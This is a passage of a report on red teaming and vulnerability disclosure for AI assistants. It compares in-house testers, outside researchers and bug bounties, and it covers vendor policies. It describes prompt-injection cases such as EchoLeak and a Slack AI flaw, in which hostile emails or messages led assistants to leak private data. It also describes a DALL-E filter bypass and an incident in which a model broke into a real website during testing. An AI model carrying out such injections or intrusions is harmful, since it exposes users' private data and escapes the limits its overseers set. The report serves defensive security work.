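Outside researchers found several serious flaws in Copilot even though Microsoft's own red team had worked on it. This is good evidence that even an experienced team cannot find everything. It does not show that outsiders find more than employees do, because companies publish few of their employees' discoveries and security firms have no reason to report the months when they found nothing.

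The cases offer less support for the idea that outsiders bring different skills. Security companies found the flaws using methods that Microsoft's own testers would recognise, but they added time and attention. Gruss told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, which is a long time for an in-house team to give to one of many products. The doctors and lawyers in Longpre's argument might find other kinds of flaw, such as bad medical advice, but these cases are not evidence of that.

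Independence made the most difference at Slack. PromptArmor could publish its findings even after Slack called the evidence insufficient, while an employee given the same answer by managers would probably have had to drop the matter. Slack had a patch ready the day PromptArmor published, which strongly suggests that publication prompted the repair, though Slack may already have been working on it.

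There is also good evidence that similar flaws occur in many products. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". Copilot used a model from OpenAI and Duo used one from Anthropic, so a fault in one developer's model cannot explain the pattern. Willison thinks the flaws arise because these products combine access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. If he is right, companies with similar products most need to hear about such a flaw, whichever model they use.

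Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January and told the public in June, hoping that other vendors would "wake up". By then it was also offering its clients temporary protection for other assistants that might have the same weakness. Longpre's coordination centre could have warned the other vendors months earlier. But more people would then have known about a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and any of them could have leaked it.

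### Objections to relying on outsiders

Outsiders cannot see inside the systems they test. Ravia acknowledges that Aim did not know which software Copilot used to decide which emails were relevant to a question, so the researchers had to use a cruder method instead of a more precise one, but it worked. PromptArmor could not see how Slack AI selected messages either. It had also finished testing before Slack AI began to read uploaded files, so it could only predict that the attack would work through those too.

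Advocates of outside research usually answer the objection that outsiders cannot see a system's internals by saying that real attackers cannot see them either. If an outsider's attack succeeds, the company learns that the danger is practical and can no longer assume that secrecy will protect the product. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the outsider may have missed a flaw that an employee would have noticed in the code. Longpre accepts that in-house teams have deeper access and describes the different kinds of testing as complementary.

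Access also limits which systems outsiders can examine. Anyone can buy Copilot, Slack or GitLab and attack an account filled with invented data. The insurer's claims assistant is not for sale, and few researchers would risk exposing real customers' files, or spend three months, to test a product only one company uses. The published cases are therefore better evidence about widely sold assistants than about the private deployments many organisations build for themselves.

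Critics also worry that outsiders will publish too soon. PromptArmor gave Slack only six days before publishing a post that included the text of a working attack. PromptArmor argued that users needed to know so they could turn off the relevant settings, especially as Slack AI had just started to read files. This was reasonable, given that Slack had rejected the report and had not warned customers, but PromptArmor could have warned them without publishing the attack text.

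The other finders waited for repairs before publishing, and Aim waited five months. Waiting does not remove the danger when other products share the flaw, because an attacker can read about the method and try it on a vendor that does not know about it. This is one reason Longpre and Appel want the coordination centre to set the publication date. A centre could not force an independent researcher to wait, but it could give people who now turn to social media a better place to send reports.

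A different objection concerns the people who do the work. Gillespie and colleagues, all of Microsoft Research, note that companies often reward outside experts with prestige, free use of the model or the prospect of a job rather than money. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tried to make language models produce harmful content. Companies also move testing from employees to contractors overseas, who tend to have less job security and fewer legal protections. Spreading the work among many people in many countries makes it harder to find out who does it and on what terms.

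Some of this work is also distressing. Testers may have to think like a racist or a sex trafficker, then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can lead to guilt and lasting psychological harm, as it has for people who moderate social media. The organisers of the DEF CON event took it as a good sign that nobody had used the therapists on call, but people who need help may not ask for it. Gillespie and colleagues' points are observations, mostly about harmful content, and they did not carry out a new study. Someone who tests whether an email can extract a claim file is unlikely to suffer in the same way, but may still go unpaid.

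Longpre and colleagues want companies to offer rewards, and Longpre notes that Google paid $12 million in 2024 to researchers who found flaws in its software. Rewards help, but a bounty normally pays for valid reports, not for weeks of work that find nothing, and it doesn't come with sick pay or a therapist. A company that relied on outsiders to avoid hiring staff would get much of its testing free.

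The finders of EchoLeak, the Slack flaw, the GitLab flaw and SearchLeak all worked for companies with something to sell. Ravia's account of EchoLeak recommends Aim's protective software. PromptArmor's post ends with an offer to monitor the AI tools that a company buys, and Legit Security and Varonis invite readers to book a demonstration. These firms pay for research partly because a famous flaw is good advertising, which gives them a motive to choose well-known products and make the danger sound as large as possible. Gruss told Goldman that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into use. That may be true, but someone selling protection for agents benefits when people believe it.

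A flaw can be real even if the researcher who reports it has a commercial motive, and other people can check the technical claim. Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and Slack changed its product after PromptArmor published. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral from George Washington University, also treats the flaw as a real exploit against a product in use. Vendors, too, have reasons to understate a flaw. PromptArmor wrote that an attacker could steal anything a user put in a private channel, while Slack spoke of limited circumstances and "certain data". Slack had a point about the likelihood, since the attacker needed an account in the workspace and a colleague who would ask the right question and click on the link, but PromptArmor also had a point about how much could be stolen.

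The sales motive is a bigger problem for the advice that comes with a finding than for the finding itself. Microsoft's confirmation of EchoLeak supports Aim's claim that Copilot had a serious flaw, but it isn't evidence that Aim's product would stop the next one. A buyer would need a separate test of that, preferably by someone who doesn't sell a rival product.

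## The case for combining them

Supporters of in-house and external research mostly agree that each leaves gaps. People who favour combining them also argue that the two serve different purposes, so an organisation should use each at the stage of a deployment where it works best.

How much a second arrangement adds depends on how far its findings overlap with those of the first. Suppose employees would find a particular flaw with probability *a* and outsiders would find it with probability *b*. The chance that somebody finds it is

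*a* + *b* − (the chance that both find it)

If *a* is 60%, *b* is 40% and the two searches are independent, the chance that both succeed is 24%, so the total is 76%. But if the outsiders find only what the employees would have found, the total stays at 60%. The case for combining them therefore depends on the two groups missing different things. An organisation can influence this by choosing which testers to hire and what to tell them.

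### How OpenAI divides the work

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI has used outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They list timing, expertise and the sensitivity of intellectual property as the considerations in choosing between employees and outsiders.

Employees are better placed to test a design that is still changing, because an outsider's report on an early version may be obsolete by the time it arrives. They are also the practical choice when the law or trade secrets make it hard to give outsiders access. Outsiders are more useful when a test needs knowledge of medicine, law or regional politics, or when a product can do something so new that no good benchmark exists. They can also attack defences that the company believes are finished. Outside testers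 of DALL-E got past its filter on sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

OpenAI does internal work first and uses it to plan external testing. Employees choose the initial areas to test because they have seen early results and know what the model can probably do. For each area, they ask what the risk is, who might be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. They then decide which version of the model the external testers will attack, give them instructions, and tell them how to record their findings. The testers can narrow the initial areas or add new ones.

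One good reason to combine the two groups is that employees can turn outsiders' findings into tests and easily rerun them on every later version. Outside testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misinformation, self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model in front of the image generator refused each bad request or rewrote it acceptably.

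A thorough briefing saves outsiders time, but it also directs them towards the places employees have already thought of, so their work overlaps more with the employees'. Ahmad and colleagues do not discuss this drawback. OpenAI gives some testers open-ended instructions and others a fixed list of threats. The insurer could do both with one firm by withholding its threat model for the first few days and then sharing it.

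Ahmad and colleagues describe their employer's practice and do not compare it with alternatives, such as spending the same money on more employees. They also admit that campaigns like theirs are expensive and that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to run them at scale.

### What contests and bounties add

In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) argue that red teaming, capture-the-flag contests and bounties complement one another, and together give defenders breadth, depth and realism. Red teaming is a structured test of a system's defences. Capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text, reveal attackers' skills and tactics. Bounties find flaws in the live product. The paper analyses a ten-day contest on language models that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in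 September 2025.

The paper makes this argument in one paragraph and does not test it, because its data come only from the contest. HackerOne also sells bounty programmes. The results are still useful to anyone hiring a tester, because they show how much attackers' skills vary. Of 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. About 98% of these players solved the easiest challenge, but only 34% solved the last, which required several steps to extract private performance reviews. Of the 124 players who solved ten or more challenges, 73 solved the last one, compared with one of the other 93.

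A deployer that hires one tester therefore depends on that person's skill. If each tester had an average active player's 34% chance of finding the hardest flaw and worked independently, at least one of five would find it about 88% of the time. This is a reason to add a bounty, which can attract many people, even after a competent firm has finished its test. However, the calculation overstates the benefit of bounties, because the players knew that each challenge had a solution, while bounty hunters have to decide whether to keep looking without knowing whether a flaw exists.

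### A sequence for the insurer

Neither paper sets out a full programme for a deployer, but Ahmad and colleagues' advice suggests that, in the early stages, the insurer could start with its own staff and bring in outsiders as it becomes ready for them.

| Stage | Who looks for flaws | What the stage passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, during design | Employees | A ranked list of harms, a map of tools and permissions, the results of simple attacks, and a test copy filled with invented customers |
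| Contracted test, before launch | An outside firm | Working attacks with their success rates, the flaws that remain, and a list of what the firm did not test |
| Disclosure policy, from launch | Anyone who chooses to | A record of how many reports arrive, how many are valid and how long repairs take |
| Bounty, once staff can handle the reports | Outsiders seeking rewards | New attacks for the threat model and the regression tests |

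The threat model comes first because it is inexpensive and lowers the cost of the later stages. An employee can spot and fix the search account's excessive permissions, so paying an outside firm to find them would be a waste. The firm should spend its time on attacks that still work after employees have fixed the obvious problems.

The usefulness of the contracted test depends on which version of the assistant the firm attacks. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing a model without its defences reveals the underlying risk, but the results may have little bearing on the finished product. Testing it with its defences before launch is closer to reality, though the test version may still lack the live system's monitoring. The insurer is mainly interested in the finished assistant, so the firm should attack a complete copy with working search and mail tools, early enough that the insurer can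 still change the design. For each successful attack, the insurer needs the full text of the email, the resulting tool calls, the software version and the number of attempts, so that its employees can reproduce the attack and write variations of it.

Some flaws will remain at launch because the insurer has decided to accept them. Whoever reads outside reports should have a list of these flaws. Otherwise, that person may spend days investigating a known problem, or dismiss a report of something worse as already known.

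The insurer has to have a disclosure policy ready on launch day because outsiders can email the assistant from then on, whether or not they have been invited to test it. The policy should give an address for reports, say what researchers may do and include a safe harbour. A bounty can wait because it will bring more reports, many of them poor, and staff will have to spend time checking each one. If the insurer already has a backlog before it offers rewards, a bounty will make it longer.

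To protect real customers, the insurer can offer the rewards for attacks on the test copy it built for the contracted firm. It needs to keep the copy up to date, or researchers will find flaws that no longer exist in the live system.

An organisation whose assistant is already in use cannot follow this order. It should probably start by checking the assistant's permissions and publishing a way to report flaws, since both take little time and attackers can already reach the system.

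### Other kinds of organisation

A small letting agency might rent a model for a website chatbot that answers questions about its public listings. The chatbot has no tools and no private data, so an attacker could embarrass the agency but would find little to steal. The agency may need only an afternoon of threat modelling and a monitored email address for reports. If it later connects the chatbot to tenants' records, a contracted test becomes worth the money.

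A bank with a security department already has testers, logs and people who handle reports, but it may lack experience with language models. It may also be unable to show an outside firm its customers' records or fraud rules, and Ahmad and colleagues give confidentiality as one reason to keep work in-house. Such a bank could do most of the testing itself, including repeat tests each time the model changes, and hire outsiders for the skills it lacks and for a second opinion from outside the department that built the defences. If it already runs a bounty programme, it could add the assistant to the programme once the staff who check reports can assess prompt injections.

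A model developer has more reason to use every arrangement, because one weakness in its model can affect thousands of products. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessments. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers about safety, that government institutes and independent laboratories had provided "an additional layer of validation for key risks". Developers can also test one another's models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did this. Anthropic wrote afterwards that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for tests.

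### What a deployer can leave to its supplier

The insurer can reasonably leave the model's general resistance to injection and jailbreaks to the developer, along with the security of the developer's own servers. It is unlikely to test the model as widely as the developer does. But it should ask which version the developer tested and whether the attackers adapted to the defences, because Google's results with Gemini show how much such adaptation can change the figures.

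The insurer remains responsible for everything it built around the model. Even if a developer truthfully reported that its new model obeys only 1% of injected instructions, an attacker who sent 200 emails could expect about two successes. The damage would depend on what the search account can access.

The insurer is also responsible for repeating the tests after each upgrade of the model, monitoring the live system and telling customers about a leak. Some duties are split between the two companies. For example, the developer may supply a filter for suspicious text, but the insurer has to turn it on and check whether it blocks genuine claims.

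### Outsiders who work inside

Some outside evaluators now work inside the developers' offices. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, in an attempt to combine that access with an outsider's freedom to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the promise. These evaluators mainly examine how a developer's models behave and whether its safeguards work, so their studies do not replace tests of a product like the insurer's assistant.

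In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

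OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will send six staff to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

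Critics say this falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The critics are right that access is limited, at least for now. It is too early to know whether even Anthropic's fuller version finds flaws that employees and ordinary contractors would miss.

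### Objections to combining them

Adding testers can blur responsibility. The insurer's employees may assume that the outside firm checked the search account, while the firm assumes that the employees did. The developer may assume that every deployer restricts the account's permissions. The flaw can then remain even after all three groups have tested the assistant. The firm's list of what it did not test helps only if one named person at the insurer has to act on it.

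Outsiders may also disagree with the company about which behaviour is acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Without these, the company decides whether the findings matter, even though it wants to launch the product.

Contractors may also depend on the client. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its report, and the client may control what the firm publishes. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot check whether OpenAI changed the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for an embedded evaluation by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group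 of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Control over access can weaken a test even when the company doesn't pay the testers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can meet. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support the point about staff.

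The insurer can reduce this dependence without hiring an embedded evaluator. It can pay the same fee whatever the firm finds, change firms every few years, and send the report to its board and the product's manager at the same time. It could also give the firm the right, which Apollo negotiated, to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Finally, tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, a misconfiguration at the contractor Irregular let models from several developers reach the internet during security tests, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website, according to OpenAI (2026). The insurer's test would be much smaller, but its assistant can send email, and an address made up for a fictional customer may belong to a real person. The test copy should be able to send messages only to addresses the insurer controls. The contract should also specify which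 systems the firm may attack, who watches the test, when it must stop, and who warns anyone it affects.

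## Which reports bug bounties and disclosure policies accept

Many companies publish a disclosure policy that explains how outsiders can report flaws, which kinds of report the company accepts and how it treats the people who send them. A bug bounty adds a reward. Both have a scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw the company wants to hear about. A researcher who reports a flaw outside the scope may get no money and sometimes no reply, even if the flaw is serious.

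### The policies of 264 AI vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle such reports. They took the companies from nine lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, maintains for buyers. The lists include model providers, chatbot builders, coding assistants and data science platforms. For each company, the researchers searched the main bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and any security.txt file, which gives a contact for security reports.

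Of the 264 companies sampled, 168 had a disclosure policy or at least a contact address, and none was found for the other 96 (36%). About 40% of the 264 ran a bounty, 16% had a policy without rewards, and 21 companies gave little more than an address. The companies with no channel may still test their own products or hire a firm to do it, but an outsider who finds a problem would have to guess where to report it.

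Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, or 29% of the 168 with some kind of channel. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each one by topic, such as which flaws the company excludes or whether it prices AI flaws separately. To check the labels, two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first author then labelled the rest alone.

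The study's figures for particular flaws are based on much smaller numbers. They count only the times a policy lists the flaw as accepted or rejected, so they exclude companies that never mention it.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions | Mentions that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
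| Data leakage from a model | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The ten policies that accept prompt injection reports come from at most 4% of the 264 vendors. If two of those ten had rejected them, the acceptance rate among policies that mention prompt injection would have fallen from 71% to 57%. The paper's introduction gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 17%, but one acceptance in seven mentions is 14%.

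The numbers are small but show a clear pattern. Companies are most willing to accept a flaw when they define it by its result, such as one customer reading another's data. They accepted flaws of this type in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). They are much less willing when the result is offensive or false text. Google, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, rejects jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing all of them may be infeasible. Other companies exclude AI flaws because the model is behaving as expected, the report shows no measurable harm, or nobody can reproduce the result consistently.

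Piao and colleagues matched incidents in a public database to vendors and found that 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. The 41% may overstate their share of incidents, because the database relies heavily on news stories, and newspapers are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist reply than a data leak that was quietly fixed.

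### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports of these flaws and provide explanations, examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists and say little more. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, directed reports of AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

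The largest group, at 115 companies (44%), is silent vendors, which accept reports but do not mention AI. This silence is not the same as refusing AI reports. The code editor Cursor, for example, has no AI rules in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Another 49 silent vendors use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms now offer categories for language model flaws. Researchers can select one of these categories, but they cannot tell in advance whether the company will accept the report.

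The third profile's name, restrictive, is rather misleading. Of its 103 companies (39%), 96 are the companies with no channel for reports of any kind, and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor, for example, rules out attacks on its AI systems, while the bank Nubank describes its exclusion of language model applications as temporary. The boundaries are also approximate, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 companies that address AI, five more than the paper's count of 48 elsewhere.

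Policies have changed quickly. The earliest AI rule the researchers found was Tripadvisor's exclusion from December 2018. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025, when the data end. Some companies' classifications, including OpenAI's, are now out of date.

A more lasting limitation is that Piao and colleagues sampled only companies that sell AI products, deliberately leaving out those that merely install a chatbot on their website. The insurer, the letting agency and the bank would all be missing, so the study provides very little evidence about ordinary deployers. Model providers, the companies most like OpenAI, had the best record in the sample. Of these, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. Nobody has counted ordinary deployers, but they probably do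 worse than the sample as a whole, since few of them think of themselves as software companies.

### The rules at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI runs two public bounties. One of them, the Security Bug Bounty, covers conventional vulnerabilities, such as a way to take over someone's account. When OpenAI launched it, the company asked researchers to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

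OpenAI partly changed its position on 25 March 2026, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) lists prompt injection first among the accepted flaws. To qualify, an attacker's text must take over another person's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. The programme also accepts reports of ways to make an agent carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways around account bans and controls on automated use.

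Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as getting a model to help with biological weapons, and researchers must apply to join. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that researchers may attack only test accounts they own and that OpenAI will not pay for suggestions for general improvements. The programme pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn at the news site DIGIT.

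The security programme pays much more. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*, and raised rewards again in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn $100,000. OpenAI also promised to pay the difference to anyone whose award from the previous 30 days would have been larger under the new rules.

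The headline figure of $172,000 depends on several bonuses at once. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, then adds a loyalty bonus for regular contributors. The total implies that the top loyalty tier is worth another 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

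Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the $172,000 figure is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid. It also cites OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for that flaw would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses. A newcomer who reported the same flaw in an old feature, without a polished demonstration, would get at most $30,000. The reports of these increases concern the security programme, so the $7,500 limit for prompt injection may well still apply.

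Google takes reports of flaws in its AI products through one programme, the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which defines most of these flaws by their effect on the victim. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal a model's parameters or persistently alter a victim's AI environment. Google directs complaints about a model's content to a reporting button inside each product. According to SecurityWeek, the base reward for an attack that changes a victim's account or data is up to $20,000 in Google's flagship products and $15,000 in its standard ones. For an attack that steals sensitive data, the maximum is $15,000 in both groups and $10,000 in other products.

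Microsoft pays according to the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. In its bounty for the business version of Copilot, the reward for inferring hidden information from a model ranges from $1,250 for a poor report of a less severe flaw to $8,000 for an excellent report of a critical one. Microsoft pays nothing for the lowest severities. For the consumer version of Copilot, it requires the flaw to work on the current version and asks for the conversation's identifier, which lets engineers find the exchange in their logs. Microsoft also forbids phishing its employees and running automated tests that generate a lot of traffic. The ban on heavy traffic makes it harder to measure the success rate of an attack that rarely works.

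Microsoft has also broadened its programmes to cover all its products. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft will now pay for flaws in another company's code or open-source code if they affect its systems. Few other companies reward a finder for tracing a flaw to a supplier.

Anthropic is the most open of the four to reports about the model itself. Piao and colleagues quote its policy as actively seeking reports on "model safety concerns" and report that it expanded its bounty to cover attacks on its safeguards. Jailbreakers can therefore report findings to Anthropic that most of its competitors would reject.

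Smaller companies have mostly not set special rewards for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that publish rewards for these flaws. Twenty pay the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine pay more and four pay less.

### Why flaws in models fit these rules badly

Bounty rules come from conventional software, where a flaw can usually be exploited every time, is about equally severe for every customer and disappears when an engineer fixes the code. Prompt injection often has none of these properties.

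Reports of attacks that work only some of the time are hard to check, because one failed attempt proves little. OpenAI's 50% rule solves this by accepting only attacks that succeed at least half the time, so a few attempts are usually enough to check a report. The rule also makes repairs easier to confirm. If an attack used to succeed half the time, the chance that it would fail five times in a row after an ineffective repair is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an attack that used to succeed 5% of the time, engineers would need 68 failures in a row to be equally confident, because 0.95⁶⁸ is also about 3%.

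But the rule excludes attacks that would still be worth an attacker's time, such as an email that works on 5% of attempts, because sending 50 of them costs almost nothing. Of Google's two strongest email attacks on Gemini 2.5, only one would have met the threshold.

Results near the threshold also depend on luck. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. If an attack's true success rate is 60%, a researcher who tries it ten times has about a one in six chance of seeing fewer than five successes. If the true rate is 40%, the chance of seeing five or more is better than one in three. A company could avoid this by asking for the number of attempts and successes, then basing the reward on how much harm an attacker who keeps trying could do.

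An injection's severity depends on what the deployment can reach, so a developer cannot judge it from the injected text alone. The same sentence hidden in a message might make the letting agency's chatbot write a silly poem and make the insurer's assistant send out medical records. Google's earlier rules dealt with this by tying scope to consequences. According to Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, Google accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets, and it accepted system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted training data poisoning only when the model's output then changed a victim's account or data.

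Rules of this kind are sensible, but they reward the finder for the last step of an attack. A researcher may be paid well for using an old trick on a badly configured product, while one who discovers a new and very effective way to make a model obey hidden text earns nothing until they also find a product with valuable data and a way to extract it.

Finally, some flaws have no discrete fix. For example, a developer can only make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. OpenAI's requirement for discrete remediation steps therefore steers researchers towards the software around the model. If a report shows that an agent displays images from any website, the fix is obvious. There is no such fix if the agent follows instructions in the emails it reads, even though this second flaw may make the first dangerous.

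Without a repair for prompt injection, it is also unclear what counts as a new flaw. Microsoft, as is normal for a bounty, does not usually pay for vulnerabilities that the security community already knows about. But it is well known that models can follow injected text, so a company could reject almost any injection as known. If it instead paid for each new wording that worked, it could pay for the same weakness many times. Judging reports by the path from the injection to the harm is a reasonable compromise, since each new path usually has its own repair.

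Piao and colleagues describe two views on whether AI flaws need special rules. The first is that a company should accept reports of any attack that leaks customers' data, whether through a database or a model, and that its existing policy covers them. The second is that models are different enough that researchers need separate rules, prices and contacts. The first view works well for the flaws in this report's insurer example, where the harm is an ordinary data leak. It works badly for a jailbreak or dangerous medical advice, because a conventional policy has no category for harm that consists entirely of text. Even for data leaks, researchers can't tell whether a policy covers prompt injection if it doesn't mention it, and adding one sentence that names it would remove the doubt.

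### The insurer's flaw in two programmes

Suppose the insurer rents its model from OpenAI, and an outsider who finds the hostile email reports it to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The attack resembles the first item on OpenAI's list, because a stranger's text takes over an agent and makes it leak someone's data. But the programme covers flaws in OpenAI's products, and the assistant is the insurer's, so OpenAI would probably refer the finder to the insurer.

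The flaw would be in scope if the claims staff had connected their mailbox to ChatGPT's own agent and the same email had worked there at least half the time. The finder would have to demonstrate it with their own accounts, which means building an imitation claims mailbox with invented customers. The maximum reward would be $7,500.

Google's programme has a similar boundary. An assistant that the insurer built on a rented Gemini model is not a Google product, so the insurer would again be responsible for the search account's excessive permissions. But if the staff used Gemini inside Google's email service, the attack would closely match one of Google's examples. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Reporting the theft of a claim file could earn up to $15,000, twice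 OpenAI's limit. If the email also made the assistant change a customer's bank details, the limit would be $20,000.

Neither programme would reward a report about the insurer's own assistant, so researchers have to report the flaw to the insurer, whose disclosure policy should make that easy. The policy could define eligible flaws by their result, such as "any way for one person to see or change another person's claim", and ask for the number of attempts without setting a minimum success rate. Researchers would also need a safe way to test. An outside researcher could take out two insurance policies on the live system and try to access one from the other, but it would be better to use the test copy described earlier.

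Some reports will also concern the underlying model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model either forward these reports to the developer or say which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. Forwarding is easier for the person who found the flaw. It also suits the company, since the developer may give more attention to a report from a customer under contract than to a stranger's email.

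### One form for many recipients

A researcher whose finding affects several companies faces all of these rules at once. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems include forms run by developers, by bodies that coordinate security reports and by public incident databases. The table lists seven of them. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University helps finders and vendors coordinate repairs, CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and ATLAS is the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

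| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No |

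Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous, while nine allow public disclosure. Reporters may still have to wait before publishing. Microsoft, for example, asks them to give it time to fix the flaw first, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

Many AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they had not known about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels for reporting flaws, and knowledge of CERT/CC or CISA was even less common. Those who found a channel often had trouble telling whether it covered their flaw. Google, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its bounty.

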